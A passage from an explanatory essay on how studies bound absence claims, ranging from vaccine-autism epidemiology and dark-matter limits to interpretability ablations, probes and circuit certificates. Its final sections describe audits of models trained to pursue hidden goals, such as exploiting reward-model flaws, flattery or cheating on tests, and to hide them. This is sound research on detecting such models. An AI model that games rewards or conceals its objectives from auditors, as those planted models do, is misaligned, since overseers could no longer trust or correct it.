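The interval accounts for random variation but not for confounding, which occurs when vaccinated and unvaccinated children differ in other ways that affect their chance of a diagnosis. Parents who notice early signs of a developmental problem may postpone vaccination, which would make the vaccine look safer than it is. Families who see doctors often may get both more vaccines and more diagnoses, which would have the opposite effect. Hviid and colleagues adjusted for known risk factors but could not adjust for everything. If remaining bias made the hazard ratio 10% too low, the corrected upper limit would be 1.13 instead of 1.02.

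An average can also hide a large effect in a rare subgroup. Suppose that 1% of children have an unknown vulnerability and that the vaccine triples their risk of autism. The overall rate would rise by only 2%, just within the limit. If the vulnerable group were 0.1% of children, their risk could be 21 times as high for the same overall rise. Hviid and colleagues looked separately at children with autistic siblings and at children with other risk factors, and found no consistent increase. But smaller groups give looser limits, and researchers can't run a separate analysis for an unknown vulnerability.

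Finally, the study counted diagnoses in a register, not autism itself. The researchers could follow a child born in December 2010 only to the age of two years and eight months, before many autistic children are diagnosed. Late diagnoses reduce precision, but they bias the ratio only if they are more common in one group. Wrong diagnoses pull the ratio towards 1 if they are equally common in both groups. If a fifth of the diagnoses were wrong, a true increase of 2.5% would look like 2%, which is a much smaller worry than confounding.

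### Aluminium in vaccines

Some vaccines contain aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response. In 2025 Andersson, Hviid and two colleagues compared Danish children who had received different amounts of aluminium from vaccines by the age of two. The study covered 1.2 million children and found no association with higher rates of autoimmune, allergic or neurodevelopmental disorders, according to Scott (2025), in *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Children*. The hazard ratios are for each additional milligram:

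| Group of disorders | Hazard ratio per milligram | 95% interval | Excludes increases above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoimmune | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.02 | 2% |
| Allergic | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 1% |
| Neurodevelopmental, including autism | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.97 | any increase |

The last row looks like the strongest result, but taken literally it means that aluminium prevents neurodevelopmental disorders. Confounding is a more likely explanation, for instance if children with early problems missed some of their vaccinations. A bias that can lower a true ratio of 1 to 0.93 could also hide a small increase. Correcting for a bias of that size raises the upper limit from 0.97 to 1.04 (0.97/0.93), so a cautious reader might take the study to exclude only increases above about 4% per milligram.

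The researchers also analysed 50 disorders individually and, for most of them, could exclude increases of more than 10% or 30% per milligram. Children receive several milligrams, so these limits allow larger total increases. If the risk grows by the same proportion with each milligram, 10% per milligram becomes 46% over four.

Very few of the children had received no aluminium, so the study mainly compared larger amounts with smaller ones. It could have missed a harm that the first dose causes and later doses do not increase. Hviid told ContagionLive that the study cannot completely exclude very small effects, especially on rare conditions.

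### "Not ruled out"

Until November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The earlier text, which Good Morning America quotes, added that researchers had found no links between autism and any vaccine ingredient. The agency replaced it on 19 November. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

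CDC's best argument is that the evidence differs between vaccines. Official reviews rate the evidence against a link as strong for MMR, but reviews from 2012 to 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The old statement covered all vaccines equally. CDC also objects that the MMR studies are observational, that they may miss vulnerable subgroups, and that Danish children follow a different schedule from American ones. It puts the aluminium in the 2019 US schedule at 4.9 milligrams by 18 months, while Danish children typically received about 3 milligrams by age two.

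Other arguments on the page are weaker. The CDC accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link, such as one in which newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B had three times the risk of parent-reported autism. But by the CDC's own account, government reviewers assessed this study and judged the evidence insufficient.

The agency also picks out a result from the supplement to the aluminium study. Among children born from 2007 to 2018, each additional milligram was associated with a statistically significant 67% higher rate of Asperger's syndrome. But the study tested many outcomes. If researchers test 50 independent outcomes on which aluminium has no effect, they have a 72% chance of finding at least one significant increase. The finding is therefore poor evidence of harm, though it could justify a new study planned in advance to examine Asperger's syndrome.

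Critics replied mainly by citing the amount of evidence. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told Pharmacy Times that researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, with over 5.6 million people. In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, *FactCheck.org* also stressed the many rigorous studies that found no link. These totals do not show how much of the evidence concerns each vaccine, so they do not fully answer CDC's point about less-studied vaccines.

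Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, objected to the standard itself, telling CNN that no scientific study can show that one thing does not cause another. This is true if "does not cause" means an effect of exactly zero. If the MMR vaccine has no effect, a study like the Danish one would need about 55 million children to exclude increases above 1%. It would need about 5.5 billion to exclude increases above 0.1%, and an increase of 0.01% would still be possible.

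No study can meet a demand to rule out a link without naming a size, whether the suspected cause is a vaccine, milk or a car seat. But it is reasonable to ask for a stated limit on the size of the link, and Singer's reply does not address that request. The Danish result provides such a limit for MMR. For some other infant vaccines, the available limits are looser or do not exist, so an accurate page would give the limit for each vaccine.

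The agency has since changed the page, but not its main claim. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" remained throughout, with an asterisk. In April 2026, the footnote in CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* still said the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. Axios (2025) traces the agreement to Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary, when he promised Cassidy not to remove government guidance on vaccines. *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that Cassidy agreed in July 2026 to support the nominee for CDC director after changes to the page. By September, a new footnote stated that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism.

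Kennedy's department has also started its own search for a link between vaccines and autism. By August 2026 it had produced no evidence of one, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026). This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the department has kept the project secret and outsiders cannot judge whether it would have found a link if there were one.

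### How a dark-matter search sets a limit

Astronomers infer from the motion of stars and galaxies that most of the matter in the universe is invisible. One candidate for this dark matter is a heavy particle, called a WIMP, that occasionally collides with an atomic nucleus. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) looks for such collisions in seven tonnes of liquid xenon, deep underground in South Dakota. A collision should produce a flash of light and free some electrons, which cause a second flash at the top of the tank. The relative sizes of the flashes help physicists distinguish a struck nucleus from ordinary radioactivity.

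Physicists express the strength of the interaction as a cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus or one of its particles presents to a WIMP. The expected number of signals is

cross-section × collisions per unit of cross-section × detection rate

Suppose a cross-section of 10⁻⁴⁷ square centimetres would cause 10 collisions during a search, and the detector registers half of them. The physicists would then expect 5 signals. If they see none, and nothing else can imitate a signal, they can exclude, at 90% confidence, any cross-section that would give more than 2.3 signals on average. (The rule of three is the same calculation at 95% confidence.) The upper limit is 2.3/5 of 10⁻⁴⁷, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres. If the detector registered only a quarter of collisions, the limit would be twice as high.

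LZ records many events from radioactivity and other known sources, so the physicists compare the pattern of flashes with what they would expect from those sources alone and from those sources plus WIMPs. In *Physical Review Letters* in 2025, they reported no sign of WIMPs in 280 days of data. For a particle about 43 times as heavy as a proton, they excluded cross-sections above 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres at 90% confidence. The limit varies with the particle's mass and with how much dark matter passes through the Earth, which astronomers can only estimate. If the true density is half the assumed one, the limit doubles.

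In December 2025 the collaboration reported a search for lighter WIMPs, from about 3 to 10 times the mass of a proton, in 417 days of data. It again found none, but it did find signs of neutrinos from the Sun bouncing off xenon nuclei, with a significance of 4.5 standard deviations. These collisions look almost exactly like those of a light WIMP, so detecting them served as a natural positive control for the search.

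### Limits from an insensitive detector

A search can exclude too much if its background happens to be low. Suppose that physicists expect three background events and observe none, which has a probability of just under 5%. An ordinary test at the 5% level rejects any signal that would produce a count this low less than 5% of the time. Here it rejects every signal, including one of 0.1 expected events, which the search had almost no chance of detecting.

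Physicists developed the CLs method in the late 1990s, during the search for the Higgs boson at CERN, to prevent such conclusions. They divide one probability by another:

CLs = chance of so few events with the signal ÷ chance of so few events without it

They exclude a signal only if this ratio is 0.05 or less. With three expected background events and none observed, the results are:

| Expected signal events | Chance of no events with the signal | Chance of no events without it | CLs |
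|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 5.0% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 5.0% | 0.05 |

The ordinary test excludes all three signals, but CLs excludes only the largest. For an empty detector, CLs is the inverse of the likelihood ratio used in the example of the cabin without bear tracks, so the 0.90 in the top row is almost no evidence against the signal.

This caution makes CLs less likely to exclude a signal that is absent. If there is no signal, the ordinary test excludes a signal of three events in about 20% of such searches, and CLs does so in only 5%. As a different safeguard, the LZ collaboration does not publish a limit more than one standard deviation below the median expected for searches with no WIMPs in them, however low the background happens to be. That median was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴⁸, more than twice the limit LZ obtained.

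The Danish MMR study had similar luck, with an estimated hazard ratio below 1. At 95% confidence, an ordinary one-sided limit would exclude increases in autism risk above 0.4%. If the vaccine cannot prevent autism, the CLs method is a reasonable alternative and gives a limit of about 6%. Epidemiologists do not normally make this correction, but 6% is a better guide to what the study could detect.

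### Secret fake signals

Physicists could unconsciously choose rules for discarding noise that also remove inconvenient events. To prevent this, a few members of the LZ collaboration secretly add fake WIMP events, called salt, to the data. They assemble the fakes from recordings made while calibrating the detector. The analysts settle their rules without knowing which events are fake, and their colleagues identify and remove the salt only afterward.

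An analyst tempted to discard a suspicious event knows that it may be salt, a fake event, and that everyone would later see the mistake. Salt also shows what share of realistic signals the rules keep. But because it is added to the data, it cannot show whether the detector would have registered a real collision. LZ physicists check this separately by exposing the xenon to neutrons and radioactive sources. Neither check covers a particle whose signals differ from what the physicists expect.

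Researchers who search for gravitational waves have gone further and tested the instrument and the analysts together. In September 2010, a small team secretly moved the mirrors of the LIGO detectors to imitate the signal from two collapsed stars merging. The other researchers found the signal, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake. AI researchers do something similar when they train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it.

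### Detection rates and independent designs

The Danish and LZ results both set a limit on a named quantity, but the physicists know their detection rate much better. Epidemiologists cannot create a known number of real autism cases to test how many a study detects, but they can check that it finds established risk factors. In the MMR study, boys had about four times the autism rate of girls, and children with an autistic sibling had about seven times the usual rate. These findings show that the registers can reveal large differences, but not that they would reveal an increase of 5%.

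More data of the same kind reduce random error but not a bias that all the studies share, so both fields also rely on studies with different weaknesses. In Japan, doctors stopped using the MMR vaccine in 1993, and researchers in Yokohama found that autism diagnoses continued to rise among children born afterwards. Changes in how doctors diagnose autism can bias a comparison over time. But parents postponing vaccination after noticing early signs of autism cannot explain this result, because no child there was getting the vaccine.

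The DAMA experiment in Italy has reported a dark-matter signal in sodium iodide crystals for more than twenty years. Xenon searches found nothing at the strength that DAMA's signal would normally imply, but dark matter might interact differently with sodium or iodine. Two other teams, ANAIS in Spain and COSINE in South Korea, therefore built detectors from the same material as DAMA's. Their combined data, published in 2025, are inconsistent with DAMA's signal at more than three standard deviations. These experiments are far less sensitive to most WIMPs than LZ is, but they tested an explanation that xenon detectors of any size could not have excluded.

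## Experiments inside neural networks: when a null result shows that a mechanism is absent

Researchers can run a neural network on the same input as often as they like, read every number it computes and overwrite any of them. This should make absence claims easier to support than in epidemiology, where no one can rerun a childhood without the vaccine. But a null result can still mislead, because the researchers may have left the mechanism intact or looked for it in the wrong form.

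A language model represents each word or word fragment of its input as a list of numbers, which a series of layers revises. Researchers run two main kinds of experiment on these numbers. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read information from one layer, such as whether a film review is positive. In an ablation, they remove or overwrite some of the numbers and measure how the output changes. The model may still contain the information when a probe does no better than chance, and may still use it when an ablation has almost no effect.

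### Backup components

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in this field, contains a minimal example of how an ablation can mislead. A network receives a 0 or a 1 and must return it. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher ablates A by setting it to 0, the output stays correct because B still carries the input. Ablating only B also has an effect of exactly zero. Yet the output depends entirely on A and B, and when both are set to 0, the network always returns 0.

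More data would not help here. The effect of each ablation would pass an equivalence test with any margin. Ablating one component at a time has a detection rate of zero for this mechanism, so a null result is no evidence that the mechanism is absent. Similarly, in real language models, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that ablating components they had identified as important sometimes hardly changed the model's behaviour, because other components compensated. They called this the hydra effect.

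The example also shows why researchers can disagree about which components belong to a circuit, the small set of components that carries out a task. The network works perfectly whether they keep only A, only B, or both, and ablate the rest. All three circuits fit the data equally well, so the circuit is non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of this kind can single out one of them. Someone who found the circuit containing only A might wrongly report that B plays no part.

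A different intervention, setting A to 1 while the input is 0, changes the output to 1 and so shows that A matters. Setting B to 1 has the same effect, and only the circuit with both components predicts both results. Adding new kinds of intervention can only narrow the set of explanations that fit exactly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

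### Ablations that leave the information behind

An ablation can also fail to remove its target. Researchers often start with a linear probe, which extracts information from a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of values those numbers can take. The researchers delete that direction, which makes the weighted sum zero for every input. If the model can still do its task, they may conclude that it did not need the information.

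The conclusion assumes that the ablation removed all the target information. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims about a model. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating its assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. They picked the ten papers by hand, so the result does not show how common the omission is. They also had two people classify 30 papers, but mostly from titles and abstracts, where few authors would list assumptions.

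In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested the assumption by training a new probe after the ablation. The experiments used small four-layer networks of five designs, including the transformer, on which most language models are based, and Mamba, which updates a running memory as it reads. Each network read a sequence while tracking one of three things: whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity), the order of three objects as they were repeatedly rearranged, or the number of open brackets. Jiang trained every combination of design and task four times, for 60 runs in total.

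In 58 of the 60 runs, deleting one direction changed the accuracy that a new probe could reach by at most 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jiang explains this with the example of a layer that stores the same answer twice, as (*y*, *y*). A probe that reads the first number stops working when the researcher deletes it, but a new probe can read the second. The model's own performance may or may not suffer, depending on which copy it uses. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the answer, and a large drop doesn't show that the deletion removed the answer from the layer. In transformers on the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, while a new probe still read the number of open brackets perfectly.

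Jiang then removed the information more thoroughly. The procedure deletes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions are gone. Deleting so many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives averages over four runs, with losses as shares of the accuracy above chance.

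| Task and design | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Model's loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Rearrangements, transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 97% | 4% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51% (50%) | 46% | 0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |

Deleting a single direction had reduced the networks' performance by only 0% to 4.9% on the parity and rearrangement tasks, which looked like evidence that they did not use the information. In nine of the ten combinations of design and task, the fuller removal reduced performance by 78% to 98%, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The bracket task shows why the comparison with random deletions is necessary, since deleting 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by more than half. The difference was much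 clearer when only 32 directions were deleted, with targeted deletion reducing performance by 83% and random deletion by 4%.

The exception was Mamba on parity. Its losses varied so much between the four runs that a 95% interval for the average includes both no loss and a total loss. In one of these runs, Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, and the model's performance did not drop. Of the 60 runs, this is the only one in which a successful removal gave a null result. It supports the claim that this network did not need a linearly readable copy of the answer in that layer, though the network may still have used a copy that linear probes cannot read.

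The conclusion also reversed in a larger model, a version of Mamba with 130 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) already trained on ordinary text. Deleting one direction lowered its performance on parity by only 0.02%, but that direction carried no more of the layer's variation than a random one, so the deletion had removed almost nothing. When Jiang deleted 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions, performance fell by 89%, while deleting random directions lowered it by 1%. In most of the tests on larger models, new probes still beat chance when the procedure stopped, so complete removal might have lowered performance even more.

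Training a new probe takes little effort and catches most of these errors. If the new probe succeeds, the ablation's null result is uninformative. If it fails, the null result is evidence only about the forms of information that such a probe can read.

### Probes that merge different states

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a general limit of probes. Suppose a model stores two numbers, each 0 or 1, and behaves differently depending on whether they are equal. A probe that reads only the first number gives the same reading for (0, 0) and (0, 1), although the model treats these states differently. Different readings for two inputs show that the model's internal states differ, because the probe has no other source of information, but identical readings may come from identical states or from different states that the probe merges. A probe that merges two states therefore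 cannot show that the model fails to separate them, even if it is tested on more inputs.

### Measuring what an ablation can detect

An ablation can miss a mechanism for several reasons, so researchers need to know how often it finds one that is there. They can estimate this with positive controls, much as LUX-ZEPLIN's physicists expose their xenon to known sources. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a test for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each active on only a few inputs. Researchers usually label a feature by the words that appear when it is active. The test checks whether the label also describes what the feature does, by removing the feature and measuring whether the model's predictions of the labelled word worsen more than its predictions of other words.

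The experiment covered two layers in each of two Pythia models, which are small language models built for research. Of 405 features with a strong statistical link to a word, 45% passed the test. Only 0.5% of comparison features passed, although they were about equally active. The 55% of linked features that failed might have no specific effect on the word, or the test might have missed the effect.

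The positive controls were directions that should affect the word by construction. For each word, the researchers calculated the direction in which a small change to the layer most changes the model's score for that word, then removed that direction.

| Model and layer | Controls detected | Controls with the wrong effect | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
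| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

The detection rate thus ranged from 7% to 100%. In 93% of the cases behind the 7% figure, removing the direction harmed the prediction of other words more than that of the intended word. The known effect was therefore absent in those cases, and the low figure does not show that the test misses most real effects. The features themselves passed six times as often as the controls. The researchers therefore did not use the controls from the larger model, and the detection rate for that model remains unknown.

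In the smaller model, none of the comparison features passed the test, so false alarms were rare. The test detected 79% of the controls, so when a feature fails the test, the odds that it has no specific effect rise by a factor of about 5. In layer 8, the test detected all 110 controls. If the controls are independent, the miss rate there is below 2.7% with 95% confidence, and the factor is at least 37. Both factors apply to effects as strong as those of the controls. The test is more likely to miss weaker effects.

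A second experiment confirmed that many of the failures were specific to ablation. The researchers switched features on in places where they were normally silent and checked whether this helped the model predict the word. It did for 100 of the 222 features that had failed the ablation test. This experiment had no comparison features, so some of the 100 may be false alarms.

### Random networks and the opposite error

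Methods that miss real mechanisms can also appear to find ones that do not exist. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI research, where several popular methods give plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and so have learned nothing.

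The paper proposes to use such networks as the null hypothesis. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* random copies of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper credits *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) with an early use of hypothesis tests on circuits.

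In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which words are typical of positive reviews even if the network has learned nothing. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

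The comparison with random networks gave another non-significant result, which does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers. A claim of absence would require an equivalence test on the difference between trained and random networks. The baseline for this test should be random networks rather than guessing, because the probe's advantage over guessing overstates what the model learned.

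### The minimum cost of a claim

More data solves some of these problems, and others require a different experiment. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a single quantity that distinguishes the two cases. They study certificates, which are rules for deciding when the data support a claim about a mechanism. A certificate with a 5% error rate leads to a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the true mechanism is.

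The calculation starts with all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. For each of them, one can work out how strongly an average trial favours the true mechanism over it, measured as the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The information distance, *D*, is this figure for the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, assuming that the researchers divide their trials among the available interventions in the best way. Any certificate that is sure to support the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

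log(1/error rate) ÷ *D*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm.

To see why, suppose that the claim is true. The certificate is then sure to support it eventually, but if the hardest alternative were true instead, it could do so at most 5% of the time. For an outcome that is certain under one mechanism and has a probability of at most 5% under the other, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio must average at least log 20, which is about 3.00. Each trial adds *D* on average, so the researchers need at least 3/*D* trials. (The 3 in the rule of three is the same number.)

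No certificate can work if *D* is zero, which happens when a mechanism that would make the claim false produces exactly the same data as the real one. For example, suppose a second network passes its input straight to its output and has two idle components, A and B. Ablating A or B alone has no effect in this network or in the one with two backup copies. Researchers who ablate only one component at a time therefore can't certify that the components are idle or that they are not. A certificate with a 5% error rate would support either claim at most 5% of the time, even after a billion trials.

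He and his colleagues built a less obvious pair. In one network, four noisy units feed back into each other, and in the other, signals only move forward. At a particular delay, both networks produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, so measuring inputs and outputs at that delay cannot tell them apart. When the researchers also recorded one internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to reach odds of 20 to 1.

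### A worked example with circuits

Their main application is to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. For each sentence, the researchers prepare a second one in which Mary gives the drink, so the answer is John. They run the model on the first sentence but replace the outputs of some heads at the last word with those heads' outputs from the second. The intervention succeeds if the model now ranks John above Mary. A set of heads counts as sufficient if the intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time. Researchers have to choose and justify this threshold, as they do an equivalence margin.

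Suppose that a candidate set really succeeds at a rate *p* below 0.9, and the researchers want to certify that it does not suffice. The hardest false alternative is a success rate of exactly 0.9, so

*D* = *p* × log(*p*/0.9) + (1 - *p*) × log((1 - *p*)/0.1)

For *p* = 0.5, the two terms are -0.294 and 0.805, which gives a *D* of 0.511. Dividing 3.00 by 0.511 gives 5.9, or about 6 trials. For other success rates and a 5% error rate, the minimum is:

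| True success rate | Information per trial (*D*) | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 67 |
| 89% | 0.00054 | 5,550 |
| 90% | 0 | impossible |

Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, as halving the margin does for an equivalence test. These trial counts are theoretical minimums. For claims that some set does suffice, the certificates of He and colleagues took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum in language models and a small test network.

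The certificates let auditors check the evidence after every trial and stop when it is strong enough, without raising the error rate. The usual practice is to estimate a success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and see whether it exceeds the threshold. In the researchers' simulations where the best candidate set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly declared some set sufficient in 38% of runs with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificates made no such error in 3,600 audits.

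### "Some circuit suffices" and "no smaller one does"

Researchers can show that three heads suffice by finding one such set, but to show that no smaller set does, they have to exclude every single head and every pair. He et al. certified both kinds of claim in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The table gives the number of interventions for three Qwen2.5 models on the task of naming a country's capital. All three models answered essentially every question correctly.

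| Model | Heads | Some small set suffices | No single head suffices | No pair suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 336 | 100 (three heads) | 800 | 114,148 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 336 | 132 (two heads) | 800 | not needed |
| 3 billion parameters | 576 | 100 (three heads) | 1,152 | 331,456 |

The total is large because the largest of these models has 165,600 pairs of heads. Each pair took only about two interventions on average. Two are usually enough to exclude a pair, because most pairs never change the answer, and a set that really succeeded 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. At about two interventions per set, excluding every set of three heads in this model would take about 63 million interventions.

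Showing that some set of heads suffices can take many interventions. In GPT-2 small, an older model with 144 heads, the best set of three succeeds 90.5% of the time on the task with names, only just above the threshold. Certifying that this set suffices took a median of almost 94,000 interventions.

The researchers do not need a stricter threshold of evidence when testing 165,600 pairs, because they can wrongly claim that no pair suffices only if they wrongly exclude a pair that does. TOST needs no correction for its two tests for the same reason. A claim that *some* set suffices does need a correction, because any of the candidates could produce a false positive.

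The upper and lower limits met in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In the other ten, the exact size of the smallest sufficient set is still unknown. For the largest model on the task with names, the researchers could certify only that this set contains between two and seven heads.

### What a certificate covers

Such a certificate is a bounded absence claim, for example that no pair of attention heads in a particular model carries the answer on a particular task more than 90% of the time, at an error rate of 5%. The claim covers replacing the outputs of whole heads at the last word, but not the transformer's other components or a direction that combines parts of many heads. It also depends on the prompts. The researchers tested GPT-2 on sentences generated from 12 templates and 149 names, and the model might use other heads for other kinds of sentences.

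"Does not suffice" is also a weaker claim than "plays no part". In the network with two backup copies, suppose a researcher replaces A's value with its value from the opposite input. This succeeds when A changes from 0 to 1 but fails when it changes from 1 to 0, because B still holds a 1. If both cases are equally common, A has a success rate of 50%, and so does B. Only the pair suffices, so a certificate could correctly exclude each copy on its own in a small number of trials, even though the output depends only on A and B.

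The result also doesn't automatically carry over to another model of the same design. He and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 small whose training differed only in the random starting numbers. With a threshold of 95%, three versions needed two heads for the task with names, and the other two versions needed three heads. In one version, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task never fell below 97%. A certificate from one point in training could therefore have been false at the next.

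## Audits of models with planted behaviours

The value of a clean audit of a language model depends on the audit's detection rate. Researchers have few confirmed natural cases on which to measure that rate, so they train a behaviour into a model, give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. Planted behaviours are positive controls for the whole audit, much as the fake merger was for LIGO's detectors and analysts. Researchers call the altered models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

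### The auditing game of 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams looked for a goal planted in a language model. The goal was to give whatever answers get high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The organisers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving extra marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned the general goal and not just 47 separate habits. The organisers also trained it not to reveal this goal.

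The teams knew that something was wrong with the model. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. The three teams with access to the model's training data answered correctly, and the fourth team, which had no access, failed.

The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a prompt about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features of a sparse autoencoder became active. One of these features led to the documents about the scoring flaws. Anthropic later showed that an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt found those documents equally well. The autoencoder was more useful when both methods started from an omelette recipe that included chocolate. The search returned only other recipes, while the active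 features included some about the scoring flaws.

If the four teams count as comparable trials, three successes support a success rate of at least 25% at 95% confidence. That rate applies only to finding this one goal in this one model. The game included no unaltered model, so it could not show how often auditors raise false alarms.

A human team cannot play the same auditing game twice, so researchers have since turned to automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from Anthropic, reports that an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts at the 13% rate would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the gain from using many agents was modest, perhaps because single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

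### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditors on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to see. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. For each behaviour, they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to disclose it when questioned.

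Researchers planted the behaviours by training models on either example conversations or synthetic documents, which describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. To keep the models from confessing to the behaviour, they trained them to imitate answers that don't reveal it (supervised fine-tuning) or used KTO, which also penalises answers that confess.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every model.

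| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Test conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with many generated examples | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated examples | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated examples | 58.0% |

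The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Five tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and KTO. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

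Detection rates also vary widely between behaviours, which an average does not show. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri conversations, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. A claim that a model lacks a particular behaviour should therefore be based on the detection rate for that behaviour, and the tool with the best average may not be the best one for detecting it.

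A detection rate also reflects the whole procedure, including how the investigator uses the tool. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without generated examples. In another case, with a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have done better or worse with the same evidence.

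AuditBench cannot show how much evidence of absence a clean result provides, because the agent never reports that a model has no planted behaviour. It always submits ten guesses, and would do so even for an unaltered model. In a real audit, someone would have to work out which of the ten, if any, was right.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

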